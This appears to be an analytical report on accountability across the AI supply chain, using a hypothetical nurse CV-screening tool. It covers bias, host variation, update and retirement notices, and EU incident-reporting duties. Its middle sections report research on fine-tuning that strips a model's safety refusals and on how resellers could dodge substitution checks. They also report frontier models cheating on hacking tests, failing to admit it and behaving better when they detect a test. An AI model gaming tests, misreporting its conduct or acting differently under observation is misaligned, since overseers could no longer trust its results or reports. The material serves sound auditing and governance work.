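This calculation is wrong when the parts' errors share a cause. If all four parts fail on the same badly scanned CVs, the tool still works 99% of the time, so multiplying is too pessimistic. Multiplying is too optimistic when one part is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose a second model checks the scores, and each model misjudges one CV in a hundred. If their errors are independent, both misjudge the same CV once in 10,000. If both learned about nursing from similar text and misread the same diplomas, both could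 be wrong on one CV in a hundred, and the second model would catch none of the first's mistakes.

Components can also each pass a fair test and still discriminate when combined. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes this problem for a hiring system with a CV parser, a ranking algorithm and a cut-off score that the employer sets. To give a hypothetical example, the parser might keep only the first 500 words of every CV. The ranking algorithm treats all nurses equally when its supplier tests it on complete CVs. But nurses who trained abroad tend to describe their training at length and put their local registration at the end, where the parser cuts it off. The ranking algorithm then marks them down as unregistered. Neither supplier would find this by testing its own component.

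Small differences between groups can also compound across stages. Under the four-fifths rule in American employment law, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it falls below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Suppose a group passes each of three stages at 90% of the best group's rate. Each stage satisfies the rule, but the group's overall rate is only about 73% of the best group's (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the system as a whole fails it.

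Sharma and Molamohammadi reviewed existing research and analysed three laws, from the EU, New York City and Colorado. They did not measure any hiring system, so their work explains how bias can arise between components but not how often it does. They also argue that no single company could see enough to audit an integrated system, even if all the others cooperated. That seems too pessimistic about detecting bias. The software firm or the employer could test the finished tool without access to its components, by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the country of the diploma and comparing the scores. Access to the components matters more for finding the cause of the bias and fixing it. For that purpose, they sensibly recommend testing components separately and together, and logging which version of the system scored each applicant.

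New York's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when the duty to test falls on a company with little access. The law requires employers to get annual bias audits of their tools. The vendors of those tools have no obligations under the law and can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. Research found that only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. Some of the others may have decided that the law didn't cover their tools, so the figure doesn't show how many broke it. A separate analysis of 116 audits that employers did file found missing demographic data and opaque methods.

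### Fine-tuning after the safety tests

Besides writing instructions, some system developers fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on their own examples. The model developer's test results then describe the original model rather than the fine-tuned version the system developer uses.

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples designed to make it obey harmful requests, for less than $0.20. The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary training sets with nothing harmful in them also weakened its refusals, though by less, so an honest software firm could weaken a model's refusals without meaning to.

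Later work found side effects that were harder to predict. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which the answers contained code with security flaws but did not mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave answers such as praise for harming or controlling humans about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. It therefore apparently depended on the context of the flaws as well as the flaws themselves.

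These experiments used models that are now old, and developers have had time to improve their safeguards, but the effects of fine-tuning seem generally hard to confine to one task. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, trained a small Llama model on 1,000 coding examples, with a low learning rate to keep the changes slight, and then asked it to continue paragraphs from Wikipedia. After one pass through the examples, a statistical test could distinguish its paragraphs from the original model's more than half the time. The experiment did not measure whether the model became less safe.

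So a firm that fine-tunes a model on past hiring decisions should repeat the safety tests as well as the hiring ones. It is the only company that can, because the model developer may never see the new version. (If the developer runs the fine-tuning service, it could test the result too.)

### The same model from different hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can host it, and its answers can vary by host. Hosts use different software and settings, and some save money by quantization, which means storing the model's parameters with fewer digits. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) documents that some quantized models in public registries don't work at all.

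In the summer of 2024 Gao and colleagues checked 31 hosted versions of four Llama models, from nine companies, against the weights that Meta had published. They gave both the same 20 to 25 prompts, collected about ten answers to each, and calculated

*D* = *S*(host, host) + *S*(original, original) − 2 × *S*(host, original)

where *S* is the average similarity of two answers to the same prompt, measured by counting the positions at which they have the same character. If the host runs the original model, its answers resemble the original's as much as they resemble each other, and *D* is close to zero. Eleven of the 31 hosted versions differed from the weights. One of Perplexity's was about as far from Meta's Llama as Llama is from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. All of Together.ai's versions passed.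 One of the three researchers co-founded that company, but they shared nothing with any host before publication.

Different answers are not necessarily worse. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between *D* and accuracy on a coding test. The method also reacts to harmless changes. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran 30 trials on genuine models with varied instructions and settings, and the method raised a false alarm in 29.

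Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, tested how well hosts' versions of its models make tool calls, the structured commands that agents send to other programs. This test is closer to what customers need, because the models often work as agents and a program can't use a call in the wrong format. Moonshot AI used its *K2 Vendor Verifier* to send 4,000 requests to each host and compare the responses with those of its own service. These are some of the results for one model, K2 0905, in November 2025.

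| Host | Tool calls with a valid format | Agreement with Moonshot on when to make a call |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot (fast version) | 100% | At least 80% |
| Fireworks | 100% | At least 80% |
| Together | 72% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 100% | 70% |
| Nebius | 84% | 51% |

The agreement score combines the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's service also made with the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. Groq's calls were all in the right format, but it often made a call when Moonshot's service didn't, or made none when Moonshot's did, which a format test alone would have missed. Some disagreement is normal, since Moonshot's own service averaged only 84% when Moonshot tested it repeatedly.

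Hosts can get poor results without cutting corners. An engineer's first attempt to run the same model on vLLM, a widely used free program for serving models, produced a result the engineer called "broken" in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. Moonshot's own service, by contrast, had made 1,286 tool calls without a formatting error.

Moonshot released a broader test in April 2026 with its model Kimi K2.6. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot had found that many odd benchmark scores came from hosts using the wrong settings, and that differences between hosts were "widespread". The test first checks the settings. It then covers reading text in images, understanding pictures, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming, although Moonshot has not published the programming part. The full test takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot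 also gives hosts early access to new models to find faults before customers do, and it promised a public leaderboard.

A model developer is well placed to run this kind of test, because it knows what its model should do and can test each host once for all of that host's customers. But Moonshot sells access to its own models, so it gains if rival hosts look unreliable. Publishing most of the test reduces this problem, because a host that disputes its score can rerun the published part.

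More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared six outside hosts of a DeepSeek model with DeepSeek's official service. The researchers, who work for Tencent, which also has a cloud business, sent 12 prompts to each host 50 times and counted how often each answer came back. All six hosts differed from the official service by more than chance would explain, while a second check of the official service found no difference. The size of the difference was only weakly related to accuracy on a set of hard science questions. One host did much worse on long tasks than on short ones, but long tasks are harder anyway, and the researchers treat the connection as exploratory.

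Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that hosts of the same model also differ in speed, error messages and the longest text they accept. Their paper, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, uses data from a monitoring service that they run. For the CV tool, a length limit could matter more than slightly different answers, because a host that accepts less text might cut off the end of a long CV.

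Resellers, which pass requests on to another company's model, have a financial incentive to substitute a cheaper one. Fang and colleagues detect this by asking about obscure facts on which the genuine model reliably gives the same answer, even if it is wrong. A cheaper model makes different mistakes. In trials with 16 models, the method caught all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or similarly priced, and it raised no false alarms. On six real platforms, 7 of 28 models did not match their references, though a mismatch alone doesn't prove fraud. Six of the seven were supposed to be versions of Claude.

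A dishonest host or reseller could try to recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Swapping the model for only some requests is also harder to detect than swapping it for all of them. *From Models to Services* (2026) cites research showing that tests based on a model's answers need many queries to detect substitution. In simulations by Fang and colleagues, two rounds of questions reached a 95% detection rate only when the share of requests diverted to a budget model passed a threshold, which ranged from 15% to 34% depending on the models. For a substitute of similar class, the threshold ranged from 22% to 55%.

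### Models that cheat on their tests

A model can also get a good result without the ability the test is meant to measure. NIST, the US standards agency, found that AI agents had looked up published solutions to some problems in Cybench, a benchmark of hacking skills. When agents do this, a high score partly reflects their skill at searching the web.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for similar behaviour in its own hacking tests, including the use of methods that the rules prohibited. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models tried to cheat, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. If the other models had a similar number of runs, chance would not easily explain the gap between these two, but it could easily explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5,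 which tried to cheat in 11.4% of runs. AISI also found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, so a software firm can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated.

Buyers now have a more current comparison in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in early December 2026. It is a public record of how often AI agents cheat on tasks in Gray Swan's tests. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

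But the institute's tasks were hacking exercises, and a model that takes forbidden shortcuts there may behave differently in recruitment. The five rates are also fairly close together, so they don't help a buyer much in choosing between the models. They are more useful as a reason to test for cheating whichever model the firm picks, for example by asking the tool to check some nurses who are not on the register and then confirming which lookups it made.

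A model may also behave better than it would in ordinary use if it detects signs of a test. Good behaviour in that test is then weaker evidence of how the model will behave for customers.

### Regular retesting and small firms

Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend auditing hiring systems at least quarterly, and again whenever a vendor updates its product, though the latter depends on the vendor disclosing the update. Auditing this often is a lot of work for a small software firm. If a recruiter needs five minutes to score a CV, 2,300 CVs take about 190 hours, or five working weeks. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act simplified documentation for small companies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but Article 9 does not exempt them from testing.

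Most of that cost comes from people's judgements, not from running the model. A firm that keeps its CVs and the recruiters' scores can reuse them, adding new ones as jobs and applicants change. It can also run a cheap check often and the expensive test only when something has changed. Gao and colleagues' method can compare a host's answers today with its answers last month, and each audit cost less than $1 even for the most expensive host in their study. The method also detects harmless changes, which is a weakness if the aim is to accuse a host of fraud but quite useful for deciding when to rerun the expensive test. The firm would have to set the threshold carefully, because a weekly check at the 5% level would give two or three false alarms a year. Fang and colleagues' check for substituted models costs about $0.67 per run even for GPT-6 Astra, or $35 a year if run weekly, plus the cost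 of preparing the questions.

None of these alarms will go off if the applicants change but the model stays the same. This is a good reason to keep some scheduled tests, perhaps once a year for a tool with stable customers and more often for one expanding into new professions.

A rule that only sets how often firms must test might achieve little. A firm could comply by running 50 CVs through its tool every quarter, but even if all 50 results were clean, the tool's failure rate could still be 6%. A regulator would do better to specify how large a problem the test must be able to detect, and for which groups of applicants. Large firms could then afford to meet the standard on their own, but many small ones could not.

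Shared testing is the best answer to this. If 100 firms each spent 190 hours building similar collections of nurses' CVs, they would spend 19,000 hours on work they could do once. A trade association could build the collection and charge each member a share, which would also stop firms from waiting for somebody else to pay. Shared tests of hosts already exist. *Token Arena* (2026) describes a continuous public benchmark that compares each host's answers to 1,024 prompts with those of the developer's own service and flags hosts that have drifted.

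The EU also has regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled settings that an authority provides for companies to develop and test AI. NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act is already changing* explains that the 2026 amendments allow the AI Office to set one up at EU level for certain systems. These appear to be mainly systems whose provider also made the underlying model. The maker of the CV tool rents its model, so it would probably have to look for a national sandbox.

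A collection of CVs used by many firms is likely to leak, and model developers may train on it, even by accident. The association would therefore have to keep part of the collection secret and replace it regularly. If all the firms rely on one test, they will all miss whatever it leaves out. Each firm would still have to test its own instructions and code, but starting with the shared CVs and scores might cut that work from weeks to days for a small firm.

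## What companies must tell each other after release

A test result describes one version of a system, but AI products keep changing after release. When a model developer updates its model, retires it or finds a fault in it, the maker of the CV-screening tool needs to know, and the employer may too. Companies also need to pass information back up the supply chain, because a hospital's recruiters may be the first to see that the tool ranks good nurses last. If the model is the cause, the developer's other customers need a warning too.

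### Updates that customers discovered for themselves

Complaints about rented models changing without notice go back to at least 2023. That July, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. They asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The share of the model's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many users took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

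The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. By their account, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was checking. A revised version of the study added numbers that were not prime and still found a fall in accuracy, from 84% to 51%, so the use of only prime numbers may not explain the whole decline. The June programs failed largely because the model had started putting formatting marks around its code, which the researchers did not remove before running it.

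For a company that builds on a model, a change in how the model usually responds can matter as much as a loss of ability. Unexpected formatting marks can break a product, just as "8 out of 10" broke the ranking tool. OpenAI offered both versions under dated names, so customers who had requested the March version by name kept getting it. A one-sentence notice about the new formatting would have helped customers who wanted to switch to the newer version.

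On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some of its expert testers had felt before release that the model was slightly off. But the formal tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version, so OpenAI went ahead. It expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it. By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and started restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

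A recruiter who used ChatGPT all that week would have worked with three different systems and then with the first one again. OpenAI could not have warned customers about the flattery in advance, because it had no test for it and didn't know how bad it was. But it could have told them that the update used a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that some testers had doubts. This would have given customers a reason to check whether the model had become too agreeable, for example whether it endorsed whatever a recruiter already thought of a candidate. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and to explain their known limitations.

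### Faults in a model whose name stays the same

A customer who requests a model by its dated name can still be affected by faults in the servers that run it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how this happened with Claude in August and September 2025. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Two more faults began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could drop the most likely next word from Claude's options.

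Users noticed the faults first and began complaining in early August, but Anthropic had trouble distinguishing these complaints from the usual ones and did not open an investigation until late August. Its own tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not sent in as feedback.

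Customers learned of the Sonnet 4 fault about five weeks after it began, when Anthropic had already fixed it. The public notice, quoted on 9 September in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), gave the dates of the fault and described the affected requests as "a small percentage". Anthropic closed the incident and published its full account on 17 September (*Model output quality*, 2025). The account reported that about 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

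Both descriptions can be true. If a share *p* of requests goes wrong at random, a user who makes *n* requests has at least one go wrong with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 0.8% of requests go to a wrong server at random, a user who makes 45 requests has about a 30% chance of being affected at least once. In practice, users who had been sent to a wrong server tended to be sent there again, so some people had a much worse month than others. A notice that gives only the share of requests affected therefore makes a fault look smaller than it is for customers.

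The effect also depended on which company hosted the model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The other two faults affected neither cloud. Anthropic was still rolling out the routing fix on Amazon's service when it published its account.

If Anthropic had told the maker of a CV-scoring tool in mid-August that it was looking into complaints, the firm would have had reason to rerun some old CVs and compare the scores. Once it had the dates of the problem, the firm could have rescored everyone who applied in that period, but it could not have known which scores were wrong. A list of each customer's affected requests would have been far more useful, if Anthropic's records allow one.

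The case against very early notices is that if a developer warned customers about every cluster of complaints, they would soon ignore its warnings. Anthropic had only scattered complaints in the first weeks of August. Posting "we are investigating" on a public status page seems a reasonable compromise, because customers with a lot at stake can watch the page and the others can ignore it.

A similar delay occurred in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes to its products, each of which made Claude's answers worse for some users:

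- On 4 March it reduced how long Claude thinks by default, to save time. It explained this in the product and reversed it on 7 April.
- On 26 March it shipped a change with a bug that made Claude keep forgetting its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. It fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told Claude to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It withdrew this on 20 April, after a broader set of tests found a 3% drop on one of them.

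Users again complained first. Anthropic started investigating in early March but could not reproduce the problems at first. It published its explanation on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change. By then some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026).

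Anthropic says the changes did not affect its API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. A CV tool that used the API would have been unaffected, but one built with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for making agents, might not have been. The 100-word limit is a real example of an upstream company adding an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic tested the instruction for weeks and found nothing wrong with it. If it had published the wording on 16 April, companies using the kit could have tried it on their own tasks the same day.

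### How much notice developers give before retiring a model

Developers are better at announcing model retirements than faults, because they choose when to retire a model. The table shows some recent announcements for companies that build on the models.

| Model | Announced | Takes effect | Notice | What happens to requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | They fail |
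| OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | They fail |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days | They fail |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 days | They go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 14 days | They go to Gemini 4 Carbon |

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months' for a specialised variant, but may give only two weeks for a preview. It can move faster in any of these cases if safety or legal compliance requires it. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, without giving a reason on its retirement page. A customer on OpenAI's community forum complained about a shutdown "without required notice". Firms that had fine-tuned those models are worse off,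 because their versions shut down on the same day as the originals and, from 6 January, they will no longer be able to train replacements through OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning.

According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. An older copy of the page gave six months as the rule. The retirement history suggests that the shorter period has become normal. Two announcements in the first half of 2025 gave customers about six months, but all six announcements since December 2025 have given 60 to 62 days.

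Developers have a good reason to retire old models, which occupy computing capacity that new ones need. Anthropic partly makes up for the short notice by naming the earliest date on which it might retire each active model. For the newest models, that date is a year after release. A firm can therefore plan for at least a year if it adopts a model on release day, but may have to switch within months if it adopts one that is already nine months old.

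Google can automatically send requests for a retired Gemini model to another model and charge the new model's prices, according to its notes, reproduced in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. It was already sending Gemini 3.7 Flash requests to a successor when it announced that model's retirement on 8 October. This approach is more convenient for customers who aren't paying attention, but riskier for those with something to lose. Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that a silent reroute is worse than a shutdown, because a shutdown causes an obvious error on the first day. This is true of the CV tool. If it stopped working, recruiters would read the CVs themselves for a day or two, but if another model quietly took over the scoring, months might pass before anyone checked it.

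Sixty days is about enough time to test a replacement model properly. If recruiters need five working weeks to score a new set of CVs, the firm has three and a half weeks to read the notice, choose a model and fix what breaks. With 29 days, it would have to test the replacement on CVs it had already scored. The firm may also have to change its method. Recent Claude models no longer accept the temperature setting, which controls how random the answers are, so a firm that had lowered it to get steadier scores would have to find another way.

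These notices may not reach everyone who depends on the model. Anthropic emails only customers who use the model through its own API, and tells those on cloud platforms to look up their dates. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Claude on Bedrock, as Google does for the version it manages. One customer asked in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a thread on Google's developer forum, why one Google page gave no shutdown date for that model while another gave 20 October 2026. A product built on a fine-tuned model could stop working if its developer misses the shutdown date.

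The employer has to rely on the software firm to pass the news on. Some firms do this well. *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a notice from the automation software company Make, named the two models that would stop working, warned that customers' automations would fail and listed replacements. Make's customers choose the model themselves, but an employer that doesn't know which model is inside its CV tool would learn little from such a notice. It would need to know whether its scores were about to change. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can read, so a firm could have its own program send an alert.

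### Who must report failures in the EU

The EU's AI Act deals mainly with information that companies send up the supply chain and to regulators. In the table, the deployer is the employer and the provider is normally the software firm.

| Who | What triggers the duty | Who must hear about it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer, Article 26(5) | Relevant findings from monitoring the system | Provider | None stated |
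| Deployer, Article 26(5) | Reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | Provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority; the deployer must also suspend use | Without undue delay |
| Deployer, Article 26(5) | A serious incident | Provider first, then importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately |
| Provider, Article 72 | Use of the system, throughout its life | Nobody by default; the provider collects and analyses the data | Continuous |
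| Provider, Article 73 | A serious incident | Authority in the country where it happened | 15 days |
| Provider, Article 73 | A death | The same authority | 10 days |
| Provider, Article 73 | A widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The same authority | 2 days |
| Developer of a model with systemic risk, Article 55 | A serious incident, and possible ways to correct it | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |

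The deadlines under Article 73 are upper limits and run from when the provider or, where relevant, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. A provider that hasn't finished investigating may send an incomplete report first. The voluntary code of practice makes the vague deadline in Article 55 specific, setting limits of 2 to 15 days depending on the harm.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date, but it probably has no hiring tools to apply to until the high-risk rules reach them in December 2027.

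A "serious incident" includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, as well as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and disruption of critical infrastructure. Harm can still be linked to an AI system when a human makes the final decision. Standard Intelligence gives the example of a doctor who relies on a wrong analysis from an AI system and injures a patient. By the same reasoning, a hospital's discriminatory rejection of an applicant could count even though a recruiter made the final decision. But a low score for a good nurse isn't necessarily illegal discrimination, and the firm and its lawyers would have to settle that question before they knew which deadline applied.

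The software firm must investigate the incident, assess the risk, correct the system and cooperate with the authorities. But Schnurr points out that Article 73 does not oblige the firm's suppliers to help it investigate. They have to help only as far as Article 25(4), on written agreements with suppliers, covers such help. A firm that rents its model through a cloud host may have no agreement with the model's developer.

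Even a cooperative developer could answer too late. If the firm asked on the first day and the developer took the 14 days that the EU's code of practice normally allows, the answer would arrive one day before the firm's report was due. If the incident involved a death, the answer would arrive after the deadline. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission says the purposes of Article 73 include detecting risks early and acting quickly. Both are harder when the law allows a supplier not to answer.

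Evidence can disappear in the meantime. The provider must not change the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes until it has informed the authorities, but the host or the developer may replace the model on its own schedule. If an applicant complains in June about a rejection in March, the model that scored the CV may already have been retired. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' parameters long term, so an investigator could in principle ask it to run the CV through the old model again, but customers can't do this themselves.

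Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers only the most capable models. It requires their developers to report serious incidents to regulators, but not to warn the firms that built on those models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and made clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, so developers have one less reason to withhold them.

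California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a similar gap for customers. Developers of the most powerful models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These are extreme events, such as injuries that follow the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

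Confidentiality makes sense here because a developer can give the state details of a theft that it could not safely send to thousands of customers. But a firm that built on the stolen model may read about the theft a year later without learning which model was stolen. An error such as misreading nursing diplomas would not have to be reported at all.

### One fault, from the hospital to the model developer and back

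This hypothetical case is set in 2028, once the EU duties apply to hiring. On 3 March a new version of the model goes live under the old name. It treats a common abbreviation for a foreign nursing diploma as a sign of an unfinished course. In May a ward manager asks why the hospital turned down a nurse she knows.

| Day | What happens | Does the AI Act require it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hospital finds five well-qualified nurses near the bottom of its lists, tells the software firm and stops using the tool for nurses | Yes, if it has reason to think that the tool threatens the nurses' rights |
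| 3 | The firm reruns the CVs, finds that all five would have scored well in February, and asks the host what has changed | Yes, the firm must investigate if this is a serious incident |
| 7 | The host finds the change of version and forwards the question to the developer | Only if an agreement covers it |
| 15 | The firm sends the authority a first, incomplete report | Yes, if this is a serious incident |
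| 21 | The developer finds the cause, corrects the model and tells the host | Only if an agreement covers it |
| 26 | The firm tests the correction and tells the hospital that it can use the tool again | Yes, a provider that corrects a non-compliant system must inform deployers |
| 30 | The hospital rescores every nurse who has applied since 3 March | Not expressly |
| Later | The developer warns its other customers | Not expressly |

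Whether anyone notices the fault at first depends on luck. Suppose the tool wrongly ranks 5% of foreign-trained nurses near the bottom, a hospital gets 40 such applicants a year, and its recruiters reread one in ten of the CVs that the tool ranks low. The hospital then has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one mistake in a year, and may well put what it sees down to bad luck. A firm with 100 such customers would have about 20 mistakes a year to compare, but only if the hospitals report each one they see. Under Article 26(5), hospitals are expected to report "where relevant", and a busy recruiter may not think one strange score is relevant.

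Privacy concerns can delay the exchange. The firm should not simply send five nurses' CVs to a company that may be in another country, but it could write fictional CVs with the same abbreviation and check that they also score badly. This takes an afternoon and gives the developer examples it can run. Anthropic credited its 2026 fixes to users who reported problems through the feedback command or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce.

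As the response passes back along the supply chain, most companies will want to stop once the tool works again. But only the rescoring on day 30 helps the rejected nurses, and it requires the developer to tell the host when the fault began as well as when it ended. The developer's other customers might include a nursing agency and a firm that checks professional qualifications, and neither would think to ask about a fault it didn't know existed. Schnurr proposes that suppliers share serious incidents connected to their component, including those that arose in other companies' systems. Such a warning could give only the abbreviation, the model version and the dates, without identifying the hospital or the tool.

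### Approving planned changes in advance

If every update to a product needed a regulator's approval, companies would either update less or avoid asking. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addresses this for AI devices by accepting a "predetermined change control plan". Congress authorised the FDA to do this in 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance for AI in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

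The maker of the CV tool could write something similar. It might commit to adopting a new version of the model only if the scores arrive in the right format and the tool stays within the error limit that the firm set before release. The plan would also set out when the firm tells employers about the change, and what it does if the new version fails. (The EU Act has its own version of this idea: changes that a provider planned for in its original assessment do not count as substantial modifications.)

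The comparison with the FDA doesn't hold for who decides when to update. A manufacturer that trained its own model can keep the old version until the new one passes, but a firm that rents its model has to switch on the date the developer chooses, even if the replacement hasn't passed. Its only other option may be to turn the tool off, unless it keeps an already tested model from another supplier in reserve. That costs money every month but would let the firm keep the tool running if it got only 29 days' notice.

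For hiring tools in the EU, the provider also assesses its own compliance, so no outside body would approve the plan. The limits need a fixed starting point, because if each update may be up to half a percentage point worse than the version before it, ten updates can make the tool five points worse without breaking the rule.

A plan like this would not have prevented the faults at Anthropic in 2025, because they came from engineering mistakes rather than planned changes. It would have been more likely to prevent the problem with GPT-4o if someone had thought to include a limit on flattery.

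### A shared incident database

Commercial aviation learns from failures that do not end in disaster through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others have been able to send it confidential reports of unsafe situations. The space agency NASA runs the system, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes aviation rules and penalizes violations. NASA removes names from the reports, and analysts who see a hazard alert those who can deal with it. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

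Schnurr suggests an industry-run hub for AI incidents, modelled on those in aviation or cybersecurity, with standard forms and safeguards for trade secrets, security and competition law. Existing AI incident databases depend largely on reports from users. The EU wants its own incident reporting to fit with international efforts such as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). In the nursing case, a hub could reveal that a hiring tool, an agency and a qualification checker all began making the same mistake in March, a pattern that no single hospital or software firm can detect.

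The hub would work only if reports identified the component. If a report that a hiring tool misjudged a nurse included the model's name and version, it would help everyone who uses that model, including in other tools. The reporting firm can supply those details only if it has an accurate bill of materials and the company hosting the model tells it about changes. The hub would also need to know whom to warn. The FAA keeps a register of aircraft and can order their owners to inspect or replace a part, but there is no register of the products that contain a particular model.

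The hub would have to warn affected companies privately about security faults and withhold the reports from the public until the developer had fixed them. If a phrase raised any applicant's score, for example, a public entry would show applicants how to exploit it. Counting reports would be misleading, because people will file more reports about a popular model than an obscure one, even if the popular model fails less often. To compare failure rates, the hub would need to know how much people use each model, and Wan and colleagues found that developers disclose little about usage.

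The FAA could offer pilots who filed reports protection from its own penalties, but an industry hub has nothing comparable to offer. A software firm that reports discrimination may be giving evidence to the applicants who will sue it. Lawmakers could limit how courts use the reports, but if the limits went too far, rejected applicants might lose their best evidence.

Pilots are also more likely than recruiters to notice when something has gone wrong. A pilot who nearly hits another aircraft usually knows it, while a recruiter who rejects a good nurse because the software scored her too low sees only a name near the bottom of a list. An AI hub that relied on reports would therefore receive many about software crashes, strange characters and broken formats, but few about unfair rejections.

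## How EU law divides the duties

In the EU, the duties to test a high-risk system, monitor it and report its failures fall mainly on its provider. The provider of the CV-screening tool is normally the software firm, which built the tool and sells it under its own name. Article 25 of the AI Act determines when another company takes over this role and what help the provider can expect from the rest of the supply chain.

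The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and amended its Article 25 in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, on a European Commission website, marks the changed passages.

| Provision | 2024 text | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 25(1): who becomes the provider | A company that rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system, or gives another system a high-risk purpose | None |
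| 25(2): help from the initial provider | Necessary information, reasonable technical access and other assistance, unless it has ruled out high-risk use | Adds three specific kinds of help; makes clear that ruling out high-risk use ends the duty to cooperate as well as the duty to hand over documents |
| 25(3): AI in regulated products | The product's manufacturer is the provider | Same wording, but machinery is no longer among the products |
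| 25(4): suppliers | Written agreement on the help they will give | Names AI models |
| 25(5): trade secrets | Protects them | None |
| 99(4): breaches that carry EU-level fines | Does not list Article 25 | Adds breaches of 25(2) and 25(4) |

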